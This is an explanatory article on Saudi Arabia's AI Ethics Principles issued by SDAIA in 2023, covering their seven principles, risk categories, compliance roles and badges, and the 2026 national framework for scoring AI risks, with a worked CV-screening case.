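# Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles and risk categories

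## From SDAIA's mandate to the seven principles, 2019 to 2023

Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles are seven principles, each with practical controls, for organisations and individuals that develop or adopt AI in the Kingdom. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the government body that regulates data and AI, issued the final text in September 2023. The text also sorts AI systems into four risk categories, and in 2026 SDAIA added a national framework for scoring a system's individual risks. Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law, according to the law firm CMS's country guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Meenagh, Koroleva and Tucker (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law*, therefore treat the Principles as the country's key regulatory framework for AI.

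### SDAIA and Resolution 292

King Salman set up SDAIA by royal order on 30 August 2019. The order placed it directly under the Prime Minister, as Amlak's *Royal Decrees* reported at the time. The King then held that office himself. A decree of the same date put the Minister of Interior on SDAIA's board, according to Ajel News' *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019). By October 2020 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was chairman, the title given to him in the opening pages of SDAIA's national data and AI strategy, *الاستراتيجية الوطنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي* (2020). *الإطار الوطني للمعايير المهنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي*, SDAIA's document on professional standards, describes SDAIA as the competent body for data and AI and the national reference for regulating, developing and handling both.

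SDAIA's power to write rules comes from a second instrument, Cabinet Resolution 292 of 27/4/1441 AH (late December 2019). Article 4(1) appears in the introduction to SDAIA's *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), the Arabic text of the Principles. Under this article, SDAIA regulates the data and AI sectors by setting policies, standards and controls, circulates these to the government and non-government bodies concerned, and follows up on compliance, all within the relevant statutes.

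Following up compliance is weaker than enforcing it, and neither the article, as SDAIA reproduces it, nor the Principles provide for fines, licences or a power to stop a system. Under the Principles, SDAIA updates the text, plans its adoption, advises, coordinates with other government bodies and measures compliance through a voluntary register. Meenagh and colleagues conclude that the Principles are not legally binding and know of no enforcement powers specific to them. They also write that SDAIA may conduct investigations and audits, but the Arabic text contains no such powers.

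Unlike the Principles, Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) is binding. It took effect on 14 September 2023 with a one-year transition period. It covers all processing of personal data in the Kingdom and processing of residents' data abroad; most breaches carry a warning or a fine of up to 5 million riyals, which may double for a repeat offence, as Meenagh and colleagues set out. Several controls under the privacy principle refer to duties in the PDPL, so a developer who ignores those controls may be breaking the law even though the Principles carry no penalty of their own.

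### From the 2022 draft to the final text

SDAIA began work on the Principles in 2021, its spokesman Saeed al-Shahrani recalled in *سدايا* (2026), a report in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية. UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the ethics of AI the same year. SDAIA opened a public consultation on 17 August 2022 and asked for comments by 1 September, according to DataGuidance's *Saudi Arabia* (2022). The better-known date is 14 September, when SDAIA presented the draft at the Global AI Summit in Riyadh. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022) treated the consultation as starting at the summit, after the original deadline had passed. SDAIA may have extended the deadline, or may only have been presenting the draft to a larger audience.

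A year later SDAIA approved the final text and announced it on social media. The seven principles kept their names from the 2022 draft. The most interesting change was the removal of a provision that two sources describe differently. A law firm's comparison of the two texts, published by GCC BDI, a Gulf institute for company directors, describes it as a waiver that let a developer build a non-compliant system if it showed good cause, namely that the system served public health, the protection of lives or the vital interests of the Kingdom. DataGuidance described it as an exclusion from scope for AI solutions aimed at public health and safety. An exclusion would have exempted a hospital system from the start, while a waiver would have required its developer to make a case.

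The GCC BDI note interprets the removal as a sign that SDAIA considers ethics fundamental to every AI project. That may be right, but the removal has less effect than it would in a statute, because breaking the Principles carries no penalty. Some flexibility also remains in individual controls, where a developer may depart from the rule by giving reasons.

The additions are easier to list. Lexis' *Saudi Arabia*, a legal news item from September 2023, and the GCC BDI note between them identify these:

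- four risk categories for AI systems, from little or no risk to unacceptable risk
- optional registration with SDAIA, and "motivational badges" for entities that apply the Principles
- ISO 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk, and the standards of the Saudi standards body, both as reference material
- three further data protection methods: data loss prevention, data governance and data minimisation
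- continuous monitoring after launch, under the reliability principle, to compare a model's operation with its design and prevent malicious use of its data and results

Law firms disagree on what to call the final text. Its Arabic cover reads "first version" (الإصدار الأول) above the date September 2023. Meenagh and colleagues call it Version 1.0, and Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) likewise has "first version". The GCC BDI note and Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* call it 2.0, but both describe the September 2023 document, not a later edition. The number depends on whether the 2022 draft counts. The GCC BDI note labels that draft 1.0, which makes the final text the second version. SDAIA's officials have encouraged that way of counting. The head of its National Data Management Office told the 2024 summit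 that SDAIA had presented the Principles at the 2022 summit, as Alkhafji News (2024) reported, and al-Shahrani also dates their issue to 2022. If only approved texts count, the September 2023 text is the first version. JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* calls that text a draft, which seems inconsistent with SDAIA's announcement that it had approved a final version.

The English summaries also differ from the Arabic in substance, though less visibly. Lexis and Baker McKenzie extend the scope to people "affected by" AI systems, including consumers, while the Arabic scope clause covers public, private and non-profit bodies and individuals who develop or adopt AI solutions. Meenagh and colleagues list a control on intellectual property under the transparency principle, where the Arabic refers only in general terms to the Kingdom's regulatory requirements. These lawyers probably worked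 from an English version with different wording. The account of the controls below follows the Arabic.

### Four stages, seven principles

SDAIA arranges its requirements by the life cycle of an AI system, which has four stages:

1. **Plan and design.** The developer defines the problem, chooses a technique, studies the risks and the alternatives, and sets performance indicators.
2. **Prepare input data.** The developer collects, explores, cleans and validates the data and converts them into a form the model can take.
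3. **Build and validate.** The developer trains, tests and tunes the model, verifies its performance and assesses its risks.
4. **Deploy and monitor.** The model goes into use, and periodic reviews show whether the design needs to change.

Each principle has numbered controls at all four stages, 77 in total. SDAIA defines an AI system as a set of predictive models and advanced algorithms used to analyse data, predict the future or make decisions easier. That definition fits a credit score or a fraud filter better than a chatbot, and so do many of the controls, which refer to features, samples and thresholds.

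| Principle | Aim | Numbered controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fairness | Prevent or reduce bias and discrimination that arise from data or algorithms | 13 |
| 2. Privacy and security | Protect data and systems from unlawful access, in line with privacy and cybersecurity rules | 15 |
| 3. Humanity | Build systems on human rights and cultural values, without deceiving or manipulating people | 8 |
| 4. Social and environmental benefits | Benefit individuals, society and the environment, and avoid causing or speeding up harm | 8 |
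| 5. Reliability and safety | Make systems work to specification and as their designers intended, without endangering people | 12 |
| 6. Transparency and explainability | Allow the people affected to trace and understand automated decisions | 9 |
| 7. Accountability and responsibility | Hold designers, developers, system owners and assessors ethically responsible, with human oversight throughout | 12 |

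### Controls that an auditor could test

The fairness controls come closest to a procedure. Suppose a bank builds a model to score loan applications. At the design stage, it identifies the groups the model may affect, chooses a measure of fairness, such as the gap in approval rates between groups, and sets the threshold at which a result counts as unfair, say a gap of five percentage points. At the data stage, it keeps sensitive attributes out of the model's inputs. While building the model, it checks the gap against the threshold and records the reasons if the model fails. After launch, it keeps measuring the gap, and if the gap passes the threshold, it must examine whether the model needs changing. Setting the threshold before building the model prevents the bank from choosing a threshold to suit the results.

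An auditor could check each of these steps from the bank's files. But SDAIA does not prescribe the measure or the limit, so a bank can follow the procedure equally well whether it allows a gap of two points or twenty.

The rule on sensitive attributes allows an exception where a system's accuracy or purpose makes it impossible to leave them out, but the developer must justify their use and identify an alternative. The definition of "sensitive data" covers ethnic origin, religious and political belief, criminal, biometric, genetic and health data, and data showing that a person's parentage is unknown. It does not mention sex or age, although the fairness principle names both as grounds on which a system must not limit its function to particular groups. A developer who wants the rule to cover them must identify them as sensitive at the design stage. An attribute left out of the inputs can still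 be kept, and the bank needs to know which applicants are women to calculate the gap.

Under the privacy principle, a developer may design a system that profiles particular individuals or groups by identifying their traits only with the approval of the chief data officer or under a code of conduct from the sector's regulator. Compliance is easy to check by looking for a signed approval, but it is less certain how much the rule protects people, because the chief data officer works for the organisation that wants the system and SDAIA gives no grounds for refusal. The PDPL backs other privacy controls, above all the impact assessment required before any processing of personal or sensitive data. For security, the developer must plan against attacks on the data, the model and the model's weights (the numerical values learned in training).

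Much of what SDAIA requires for transparency and accountability is paperwork, so compliance can be checked. Before an organisation buys or adopts a third-party system, it must make sure the supplier has attended to AI ethics and that all the documentation is accessible and traceable. This is hard to do for a proprietary model if the vendor treats the training data as a trade secret. A system also needs an information section with an overview of the model's decisions, a way to log and resolve complaints, and a record of faults, breaches and leaks. The accountability principle requires someone to approve the data sets before model development starts, and the responsible bodies to sign off the model after testing and user acceptance. The people who design, develop and implement a system must be named, and stakeholders must be able to contact them.

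The translation also matters for the accountability principle. In Baker McKenzie's summary, the principle holds vendors, procurers and "the technology itself" ethically responsible and liable. The Arabic text confines ethical responsibility to designers, developers, system owners and assessors. The Arabic version is more workable because all of these are natural or legal persons.

### Controls that depend on judgement

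The reliability and safety principle is somewhere in the middle. A developer must check how the system behaves in unexpected scenarios, and stakeholders must approve the integration tests, but the developer decides what counts as a pass. A firmer control at the build stage requires human oversight of systems whose decisions have irreversible effects or concern the preservation of life. Although that control is about oversight, it ends with a statement that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Arabic wording is the softer "should not" (لا ينبغي), though Meenagh and colleagues call it a prohibition. SDAIA defines neither practice, so a city that runs face recognition on its street cameras would have to decide for itself when surveillance becomes "mass".

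SDAIA also leaves open how much explanation people are owed, making the degree of transparency depend on a system's context, purpose and possible outcomes. In an annex on explanation reports, it acknowledges that better explanations sometimes reduce a system's performance, and recommends a cost-benefit analysis to justify the level chosen. An auditor can ask to see the analysis, but whether it struck the right balance is a matter of opinion.

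The humanity principle leaves the most room for interpretation. Designers must determine how a system will conform to basic human rights and to Saudi Arabia's cultural and social values, and after launch they must periodically review it for conflicts with both. SDAIA does not list the values or say whose interpretation of them prevails. An assessor can confirm that a developer wrote the analysis and carried out the reviews, but two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same history tutor or matchmaking app conforms, without either misreading the text. The rule against deceiving or manipulating people is more definite, because testers can look for particular design tricks.

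One argument for open wording is that the same text has to cover hospitals, banks and ministries. The GCC BDI note also praises the principles-based approach as "holistic and evolving", in contrast to a static box-ticking exercise. But open wording means developers cannot know in advance whether a system conforms, and this is hardest for foreign companies without local advice on what the values require.

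The social and environmental benefit principle has the same problem, though less is at stake. After launch, the system owner must keep assessing the system's social, cultural, economic and environmental effects against goals set at the design stage. SDAIA names no indicator for any of these effects. The controls don't mention even energy use, which an operator could measure with a meter.

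## The four risk categories and the duties of developers and users, 2023

How far the controls apply to a system depends on which of SDAIA's four risk categories it falls into.

| Risk category | SDAIA's examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no risk | Spam filters | No restrictions, but SDAIA recommends following the Principles |
| Limited risk | Technical programs related to function (or jobs), development and performance | The Principles apply |
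| High risk to fundamental human rights | None | Assessments before and after conformity, plus the Principles and relevant law |
| Unacceptable risk to people's safety, livelihoods and rights | Social classification, exploitation of children, distortion of behaviour that is likely to cause physical or psychological harm | Not permitted |

Obligations begin with the limited category. A company that writes a spam filter may ignore all 77 controls, because SDAIA only recommends them. Lexis's summary makes ethical compliance a condition of being free from restrictions, but the Arabic text contains no such condition.

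The example for limited risk is ambiguous because the Arabic word الوظيفة can mean either "function" or "job". SDAIA may have meant ordinary software in general or human resources software in particular, and the difference matters to anyone who sells recruitment tools.

SDAIA gives no examples of high-risk uses. A tool that ranks patients for surgery would surely qualify, and one that sets insurance prices might. The awkward phrase "assessments before and after conformity" probably means conformity assessments, which check that a system meets stated requirements, once before launch and again in use. SDAIA does not say who carries out these checks, what procedure or pass mark applies, how far apart the checks should be, or what happens to a system that fails.

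The Principles also give no rule for borderline cases. One reliability control calls for measures to match the system's risk from the design stage, which suggests that developers classify their own systems. They have a reason to choose the lower category, since it means less work. Developers can ask SDAIA, which commits to answering questions about the Principles, but they are not required to.

In the entry on unacceptable risk, SDAIA prohibits these systems but then requires them to follow the Principles and take account of relevant law, which makes no sense for a prohibited system. This sentence was probably carried over from the high-risk entry by mistake. The GCC BDI note interprets the entry as a ban on developing such systems. The Arabic text only prohibits them, without distinguishing development from sale or use.

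### Social scoring, mass surveillance and human oversight

SDAIA addresses social scoring in two places. Under the reliability principle, it says AI systems "should not" be used for social scoring, and in the risk categories, it lists "social classification" as an example of unacceptable risk, which is not permitted. The two Arabic terms probably both refer to grading people by their conduct, and developers are safer following the stricter wording in the risk categories.

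The Principles mention mass surveillance only in the softer passage, not among the examples of unacceptable risk. A company that builds a citywide tracking system could therefore argue that its product is high-risk, and so lawful after assessment. The argument is weak, because the list of examples is not exhaustive and tracking a whole population plainly affects people's rights. But SDAIA could have settled the matter by adding mass surveillance to the list.

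The restriction covers the state as well as companies, and the Principles do not exempt the police or the security services. Oversight is the weak point. One of SDAIA's three agencies, the National Information Center, operates national data infrastructure, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026). If a ministry ran a surveillance system on that infrastructure, SDAIA would be assessing a project it was involved in. The Principles do not set up an independent body that residents could complain to.

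The rule on human oversight of irreversible and life-and-death decisions applies whether a system's risk is limited or high. It clearly covers a model that allocates donor organs, but probably not one that rejects loan applications, since the applicant can apply again.

One of SDAIA's accountability controls requires that authorised users be able to intervene in the system's decisions, so monitoring the system without being able to intervene would not be enough. SDAIA does not say whether a person has to approve each decision in advance. The checklist in Annex C includes a question about whether the organisation has a plan for stopping a system that misbehaves.

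### Who does what

Developers and system owners have different duties, although SDAIA does not always distinguish them. The developer protects the model from tampering and decides how much to disclose to each group of stakeholders. The system owner minimizes potential harm and corrects the system when reviews find harmful results. The owner is also responsible for "designing and implementing" the system so that it protects personal data. This duty poorly fits a hospital that buys a finished product, since in practice it can only choose one that already protects personal data. End users, who consume the goods or services an AI system produces, have no duties.

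Every organisation covered by the Principles must also appoint people to look after AI ethics. SDAIA describes four roles:

- The head of the organisation, or its data management officer, approves the ethics plan and the annual ethics report, assigns the other roles and deals with SDAIA.
- The compliance officer leads on strategy, reviews the plan and makes sure that outside parties respect data protection principles. In public bodies this officer reports directly to the data management officer.
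- The responsible AI officer runs the work from day to day, which includes drafting the plan, setting performance indicators and training staff.
- The system assessor audits AI systems and reports on how the organisation develops, deploys and buys them.

The compliance officer escalates problems to the head or data management officer, who may refer them to SDAIA. The annual report needs only internal approval, and reports to SDAIA are optional.

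The assessor may be a person or a company, but SDAIA does not require the assessor to be accredited or independent of the team that built the system. It also does not adjust the roles to the size of the organisation. A ministry can fill them easily, but a start-up with five employees would have to give some people more than one role, and SDAIA does not say whether the person who trained a model may also audit it.

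### The tools and the checklist

Annex A describes ten tools for putting the Principles into practice.

| Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|
| AI fairness report | Tell the public in plain language which fairness criteria a system uses and why |
| Ethical impact assessment | Estimate the effects on individuals and communities, and help decide whether the system should go into use |
| Privacy and security standards | Refer organisations to outside standards, such as those of ISO and the US standards institute NIST |
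| Reliable architecture | Build the requirements into the way a system senses its surroundings, plans and acts |
| Algorithm assessment | Inform people about the algorithms in use, their weights and the human oversight of them |
| Fairness assessment | Compare a model's performance across groups |
| Explanation report | Explain how the system works and why it produces its outputs |
| Algorithm audit | Look systematically and continuously for unexpected behaviour |
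| Safety self-assessment | Check accuracy, reliability, security and robustness at every stage and record the results |
| Data protection methods | Protect data through encryption, masking, pseudonyms and similar techniques |

The fairness assessment is the most practical of these because SDAIA names eight software packages for it, including Microsoft's Fairlearn and Google's What-If Tool. The architecture entry states little more than that a system should observe, plan and do only what the requirements allow. SDAIA does not tie any tool to a risk category. The ethical impact assessment and the algorithm audit would be obvious choices for the missing high-risk procedure, but developers of high-risk systems have no specific duty to use either.

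Annex C is a checklist of 75 questions: 28 on planning and design, 14 on preparing data, 13 on building and validating, and 20 on deployment and monitoring. More than a third of the questions therefore apply before anyone has collected data, when changes are easiest to make. The checklist labels each question with the name of a principle.

Some of SDAIA's questions go further than the numbered controls. SDAIA asks whether people can obtain compensation for harm and whether the organisation tells them how. It also asks whether the developer has checked if the system encourages people to grow attached to it, which is more relevant to chatbots than most of the controls are.

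The checklist has gaps as a test of compliance. SDAIA sets no score and no minimum number of satisfactory answers. Several entries combine two or three questions, so an organisation that has written a fallback plan but never tested it cannot answer with a single yes or no. One planning question covers only whether a "commercial trade-off" was assumed, a phrase that may be a mistranslation of the English "trade-off".

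A separate column shows whether each question is binding on third parties. It marks "yes" for the question about sensitive attributes in the model and "no" for the questions about testing for bias and whether the model can be explained, although a buyer can rarely test a supplier's model as thoroughly as the supplier can. SDAIA does not explain how the "yes" questions would bind a supplier, but a contract is the most likely way.

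### Registration and badges

For organisations that choose to register, SDAIA measures compliance by their progress on the checklist, the results of internal or external assessments, their own goals and indicators, and the badges they hold. Much of this evidence comes from the organisations themselves.

The Principles state that a guide to the badges would follow. Zawya's *SDAIA explores AI regulation and governance in the Kingdom* now lists five levels (Aware, Adopting, Compliant, Assured and Pioneer) and says a badge is valid for one year. Saudi Gazette calls the top level "Leader", probably a different translation of the same word. Since "Compliant" is only the third level, an organisation can apparently earn a badge before it complies. Awarding badges at the lower levels makes sense as encouragement, but customers need to know which level a badge represents.

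Applicants go through an assessment on SDAIA's National Data Governance platform, and the most committed may also receive an accreditation certificate, according to Zawya's *SDAIA grants accreditation certificate to AI service providers in Saudi Arabia*. Public and private bodies can use a self-assessment tool on the same platform.

The only published figure on uptake comes from Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA's National Data Management Office Director Awards AI Service Provider Accreditation Certificates*, an undated Saudi Press Agency report. At the end of a two-day meeting in Riyadh, attended by more than 700 officials from government and business, SDAIA gave certificates to 40 entities that had met its requirements for maturity in AI ethics. The report does not give the number of organisations that had registered, held each badge or failed the assessment. The certificates therefore show that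 the scheme was running, but not what share of Saudi developers follow the Principles.

### How far the Principles bind

Much of the Principles' wording is mandatory. SDAIA defines the organisations concerned as those that must comply, and many controls use the word "must". Some lawyers read this wording literally. The GCC BDI note describes limited-risk and high-risk systems as "required to comply", and Baker McKenzie writes that the Principles "shall apply" to all AI stakeholders. Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law Saudi Arabia* calls the Principles the country's first AI legal framework.

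Meenagh and colleagues make the stronger argument, that the Principles are non-binding. The word "must" shows what SDAIA expects but does not create a sanction.

The Principles can still become binding in other ways. SDAIA may work with government bodies to implement them in the sectors those bodies supervise. A regulator with licensing powers could make compliance a condition of a licence, and a public buyer could require it in a tender. DGA Group advises companies to treat Saudi consultations and guidelines as signs of future procurement requirements.

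Some duties are already binding because they come from other laws. The PDPL applies to personal data in a spam filter as much as in a high-risk system, whether or not the Principles restrict the system. Developers must also obey the "relevant law" mentioned in the high-risk entry regardless of the Principles, so the Principles add only the two assessments for high-risk systems.

Registration is voluntary but may become mandatory. In April 2026 SDAIA opened a consultation on a draft Responsible AI Policy that would require private companies to register if they develop, operate or deploy AI services and products. Large companies and high-risk sectors would have to register first, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation on draft Responsible AI*. In September 2026 the OECD policy database entry *Responsible AI Policy* (2026) listed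 the policy as binding but still "proposed or under development".

### A worked case: screening CVs

If a retailer in Jeddah buys a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, the vendor is the developer and the retailer is the system owner.

The retailer first has to determine the tool's risk category. If SDAIA meant "jobs" in its example of limited risk, the tool fits that example, because human resources software usually deals with jobs, development and performance. If SDAIA meant "function", the retailer has to decide whether the tool poses a high risk to fundamental rights. It could reasonably conclude that it does, because a biased ranking can shut a whole group out of work. High risk is the cautious choice. It adds the two assessments, and the Principles do not prevent the retailer's own assessor from carrying out both.

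The head of the company then approves an ethics plan. The compliance officer checks that the vendor respects data protection principles, the responsible AI officer trains the recruiters, and the assessor audits the purchase. If the tool infers traits such as diligence from a CV, the privacy principle also requires approval for that profiling. Another privacy control bars automated decisions based on details that identify a person, so the tool should remove names and photographs before it ranks candidates.

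The checklist requires the retailer to state which groups have been disadvantaged in the past and what gap in results it will tolerate. SDAIA lets it measure that gap as either a difference or a ratio. If the tool shortlists 60 of 1,000 men and 40 of 1,000 women, the difference is two percentage points, which is within a limit of five. But a woman's chance of being shortlisted is a third lower than a man's, so the same tool might well fail if the retailer measured the ratio.

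The checklist also includes a question about whether recruiters can override the ranking, so that they do not rely on it too heavily. The stricter rule on human oversight probably does not apply, since a rejected applicant can look for work elsewhere.

Explanations are less straightforward because the checklist covers whether *end users* learn the reasons for the system's outputs, and under SDAIA's definition the end user may be the recruiter. A retailer that looked only at the checklist could explain the ranking to its own staff but not to applicants. The transparency controls are broader and let anyone affected by a system ask its owner or developer for clarification, so a rejected applicant should be able to ask why.

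If the retailer ignores all this, SDAIA can do little under the Principles except withhold a badge. But the retailer risks a warning or a fine if it runs the CVs through the tool without the impact assessment that the PDPL requires.

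## From risk categories to risk scores, 2024 to 2026

Under the Principles, developers judge for themselves how risky a system is. SDAIA next published documents on particular technologies and on AI adoption in government, and in 2026 it published a method for judging risk.

### Guidance after the Principles

SDAIA's guidance on generative AI deals with chatbots and similar tools, which the Principles fit poorly. According to CMS, the guidance is non-binding and covers transparency, accountability, privacy, human oversight and risk management. Most of these subjects are also in the Principles, but the guidance is meant for a wider audience. SDAIA wrote a 2025 edition for the general public, with a section on the risks and ways to reduce them.

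SDAIA has also issued guidance on deepfakes, which are realistic fake video or audio of real people. The Principles' general rule against deceiving people already covers deepfakes. An analysis by the consultancy Access Partnership, *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026), counts the guidance among the foundations of a stricter policy that SDAIA drafted in 2026.

SDAIA unveiled the AI Adoption Framework at the third Global AI Summit in September 2024. It announced at the same time that 23 government entities had set up AI offices, according to Ajel News' *SDAIA Launches AI Framework to Promote Ethical, Responsible Use of Advanced Technologies* (2024). Such an office would be a suitable place for the ethics roles that the Principles create. In June 2026 SDAIA, which also regulates the risks of AI, consulted on an "AI First" policy to increase the use of AI in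 public bodies.

Security guidance comes from a separate regulator, the National Cybersecurity Authority, which sets cybersecurity controls and monitors compliance with them. It published a draft of its *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026) on 5 July and took comments until 5 August. The draft has four domains (governance, defence, resilience and third-party cybersecurity) and covers both generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The third-party domain could help organisations that buy their models from suppliers.

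### The 2026 Framework: date, scope and definition of risk

Sources give different dates for the 2026 Framework. The law firm Gowling WLG writes that SDAIA published it in April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* dates its adoption to 14 July, and Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reported the launch the same day. Elshaeri's *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (2026) still presented it as new on 29 September. SDAIA probably released the text in April and launched it formally in July.

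The US International Trade Administration's undated note *Saudi Arabia ICT* describes the Framework as a draft open for consultation that separates low-risk from high-risk applications. This doesn't match the published method, which has four levels and applies them to individual risks, so the note may describe an earlier draft.

The Framework covers every government and private organisation in the Kingdom, whatever its sector or experience with AI. It concentrates on high-impact systems, which Gowling WLG says include predictive models, image analysis and large language models. SDAIA wrote it for developers, operators and policymakers, and it sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. SDAIA grounds the Framework in Islamic values such as justice, human dignity and doing no harm. The Framework restates the seven principles of 2023, which remain the ethical basis, and adds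 a procedure.

Like the Principles, the Framework is guidance. The news site Akhbaar24 reported that SDAIA launched it as an advisory reference. Gowling WLG expects the Framework's accountability principles to influence future enforcement and liability decisions. This is plausible because a court or regulator looking for a standard of reasonable care would have few other Saudi texts to consult.

SDAIA defines risk as a combination of the likelihood that a system causes unwanted harm, the severity of that harm, and uncertainty about how the model behaves with its data and surroundings. The harm may affect individuals, organisations, or society and the environment. It usually comes from poor data, flawed model design, faulty connections with other systems, unpredictable users, or weak organisational controls.

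SDAIA gives several reasons for treating AI separately from ordinary software. Many systems contain models or data from outside suppliers, good standard measurements are scarce, and laboratory tests rarely reproduce the full range of real conditions. Performance can also drift after launch as data change or developers retrain the model. A single assessment before launch would miss this, so SDAIA makes the process continuous.

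### Five phases

Gowling WLG sets out the process in five phases:

1. **Define context and scope.** The organisation describes the system, its permitted and forbidden uses, its inputs and outputs, and the points at which a person must check its work. It also decides which changes will trigger a new risk assessment.
2. **Identify risks.** It sorts the risks into seven kinds and records whether each comes from a person or the system, whether it is intentional, and whether it would appear before or after launch.
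3. **Assess risks.** It rates the likelihood and impact of each risk and multiplies the two ratings.
4. **Treat risks.** It avoids, mitigates, transfers or accepts each risk. Every safeguard has an owner, a timetable and measures of success. The organisation then assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to approve the system, launch it with conditions, limit it or stop it.
5. **Monitor and review.** It tracks errors, fairness and changes in the data against warning levels, updates its risk register, and investigates incidents.

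Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks* counts four phases because it combines identification with assessment. The steps are the same.

The fourth phase is more specific than the Principles about what must follow a bad result. The Principles require a developer whose model fails its own fairness threshold to record the reasons, and the Framework also requires a formal decision about the system's future. An organisation may pass some of the risk to a supplier or insurer by contract, but it keeps its governance duties. For example, the retailer that buys a CV-screening tool could make the vendor pay for a discrimination claim but would still have to monitor the tool.

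Each organisation sets its own limits on the risks it may accept, so two hospitals with the same system and the same scores could both follow the method and reach different decisions. SDAIA asks organisations to regularly review the risks they have accepted.

### Seven kinds of risk

Accounts of the seven kinds of risk also conflict. Gowling WLG gives this list:

| Kind of risk | Examples |
|---|---|
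| Bias, discrimination and harm | Unfair treatment, hate speech, unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Data leaks, identity theft, system weaknesses |
| Misinformation | Wrong or misleading outputs, information bubbles |
| Harmful use | Disinformation, spying, fraud, cyberattacks |
| Human-machine interaction | Excessive trust, loss of human control |
| Socioeconomic and environmental impacts | Inequality, job losses, carbon footprint |
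| Safety and limitations | Unintended actions, poor reliability, several systems interacting badly |

The newspaper Okaz instead lists privacy and data protection, cybersecurity, fairness, reliability and safety, transparency, accountability, and social and environmental risks. This list nearly matches the AI Ethics Principles, but it separates privacy from security and omits the principle of humanity.

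Gowling WLG's version is more likely than Okaz's to match the Framework. It comes with examples and fits the rest of the procedure. It also closely matches the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that MIT researchers published in 2024. The Repository also classifies risks by source, intent and timing. Okaz may have condensed the document or confused its principles with its risks.

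The choice of list affects which risks an organisation looks for. A bank working from Okaz's version would have no heading for fraudsters who misuse its chatbot or for staff who trust it too much. Gowling WLG's version has headings for both, but no separate one for decisions that nobody can explain.

### How the score works

The organisation rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 4 and multiplies them to get a risk level. Likelihood depends on how widely people use the system, how strong the safeguards are, how easily things could go wrong and whether similar problems have happened before. Impact depends on how severe the harm is, how many people or systems it affects, how sensitive the data or decisions are and how quickly the organisation could repair the damage. SDAIA reserves "catastrophic" impact for cases such as threats to public safety, loss of basic rights and large leaks of sensitive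 data.

| Likelihood in a year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, under 1% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |
| Unlikely, 1–10% (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Likely, 10–50% (3) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
| Near-certain, 50% or more (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |

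Three of the 16 cells are low, seven medium, five high and one catastrophic. A risk reaches the top level only if its impact is catastrophic and it has at least a 50% chance of happening within a year. A 40% yearly chance of a large leak of medical records would score 12, the same as a near-certain harm of high impact.

A rare catastrophe scores 4, and so does a near-certain harm of low impact, such as a chatbot that regularly gives the wrong opening hours. Few managers would give these two risks equal attention, but the score does not distinguish between them.

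This happens because the ratings rise in equal steps while the probabilities do not. Moving from "rare" to "near-certain" multiplies the rating by four but the probability by more than 50. A 2% chance of high impact and a 40% chance of medium impact both score 6. Their expected harm is equal only if the high-impact event is 20 times as bad, and SDAIA's four impact ratings do not measure how many times worse one impact is than another.

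The number of requests a system handles also affects its risk score. If a system handles a million requests a year and makes a particular serious error once in 100,000 requests, its owner should expect about ten such errors a year. The likelihood is then "near-certain", even though each user faces a tiny risk. For widely used systems, the score will therefore often depend on the impact rating alone.

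A simple matrix still has advantages. Managers and regulators can read it without statistical training, and it does not require precise probabilities, which few organisations have the data to estimate. It works reasonably well for a first sorting of risks, but an organisation that used it to decide which risks to accept would need an additional rule, such as having senior managers review every risk of catastrophic impact regardless of its score.

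The choice of method changes the result for the CV-screening tool. Its gap of two percentage points between men and women could pass under the Principles, depending on the retailer's threshold. Under the Framework, the likelihood is 4 because the unequal treatment is already happening. The score is then 8, a high risk, if the impact is rated medium, or 4, a medium risk, if the impact is rated low. The retailer now uses its discretion to rate the impact instead of to set the threshold.

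### Uncertainty is missing from the formula

SDAIA's definition of risk includes uncertainty, but the formula uses only likelihood and impact. Suppose two hospitals each estimate a 5% yearly chance that a triage model misses an emergency, and both rate the impact as high. Both risks score 6, even though one hospital has two years of records and the other has a new model and admits that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 40%.

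The second hospital could account for its uncertainty by using the top of its range. This would raise its likelihood rating to 3 and its score to 9, moving the risk from medium to high. Gowling WLG's account of the scoring includes no instruction to do this. Monitoring after launch should reduce the uncertainty, but too late to inform the decision to launch.

### The drafting assistant

In SDAIA's worked example, a government agency uses a large language model to help staff write internal reports. The model produces periodic updates, memos, meeting summaries and first drafts. It runs on internal or approved government infrastructure and handles only non-sensitive, unclassified information, and a person reviews everything it writes before use.

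The agency identifies eight risks and takes them through all five phases, and all eight come out as medium. Gowling WLG values the example because it shows that careful work can produce a documented and justified risk position for a tool that appears low-stakes.

The example is weaker as a demonstration of the scoring. All eight risks fall into the medium band, which is the largest, so the example doesn't show how an organisation should set priorities between levels or handle a risk that scores 12. It also doesn't show how eight medium risks add up, since the method scores each risk separately and has no total for the system. If each had a 5% chance of occurring in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 34%.

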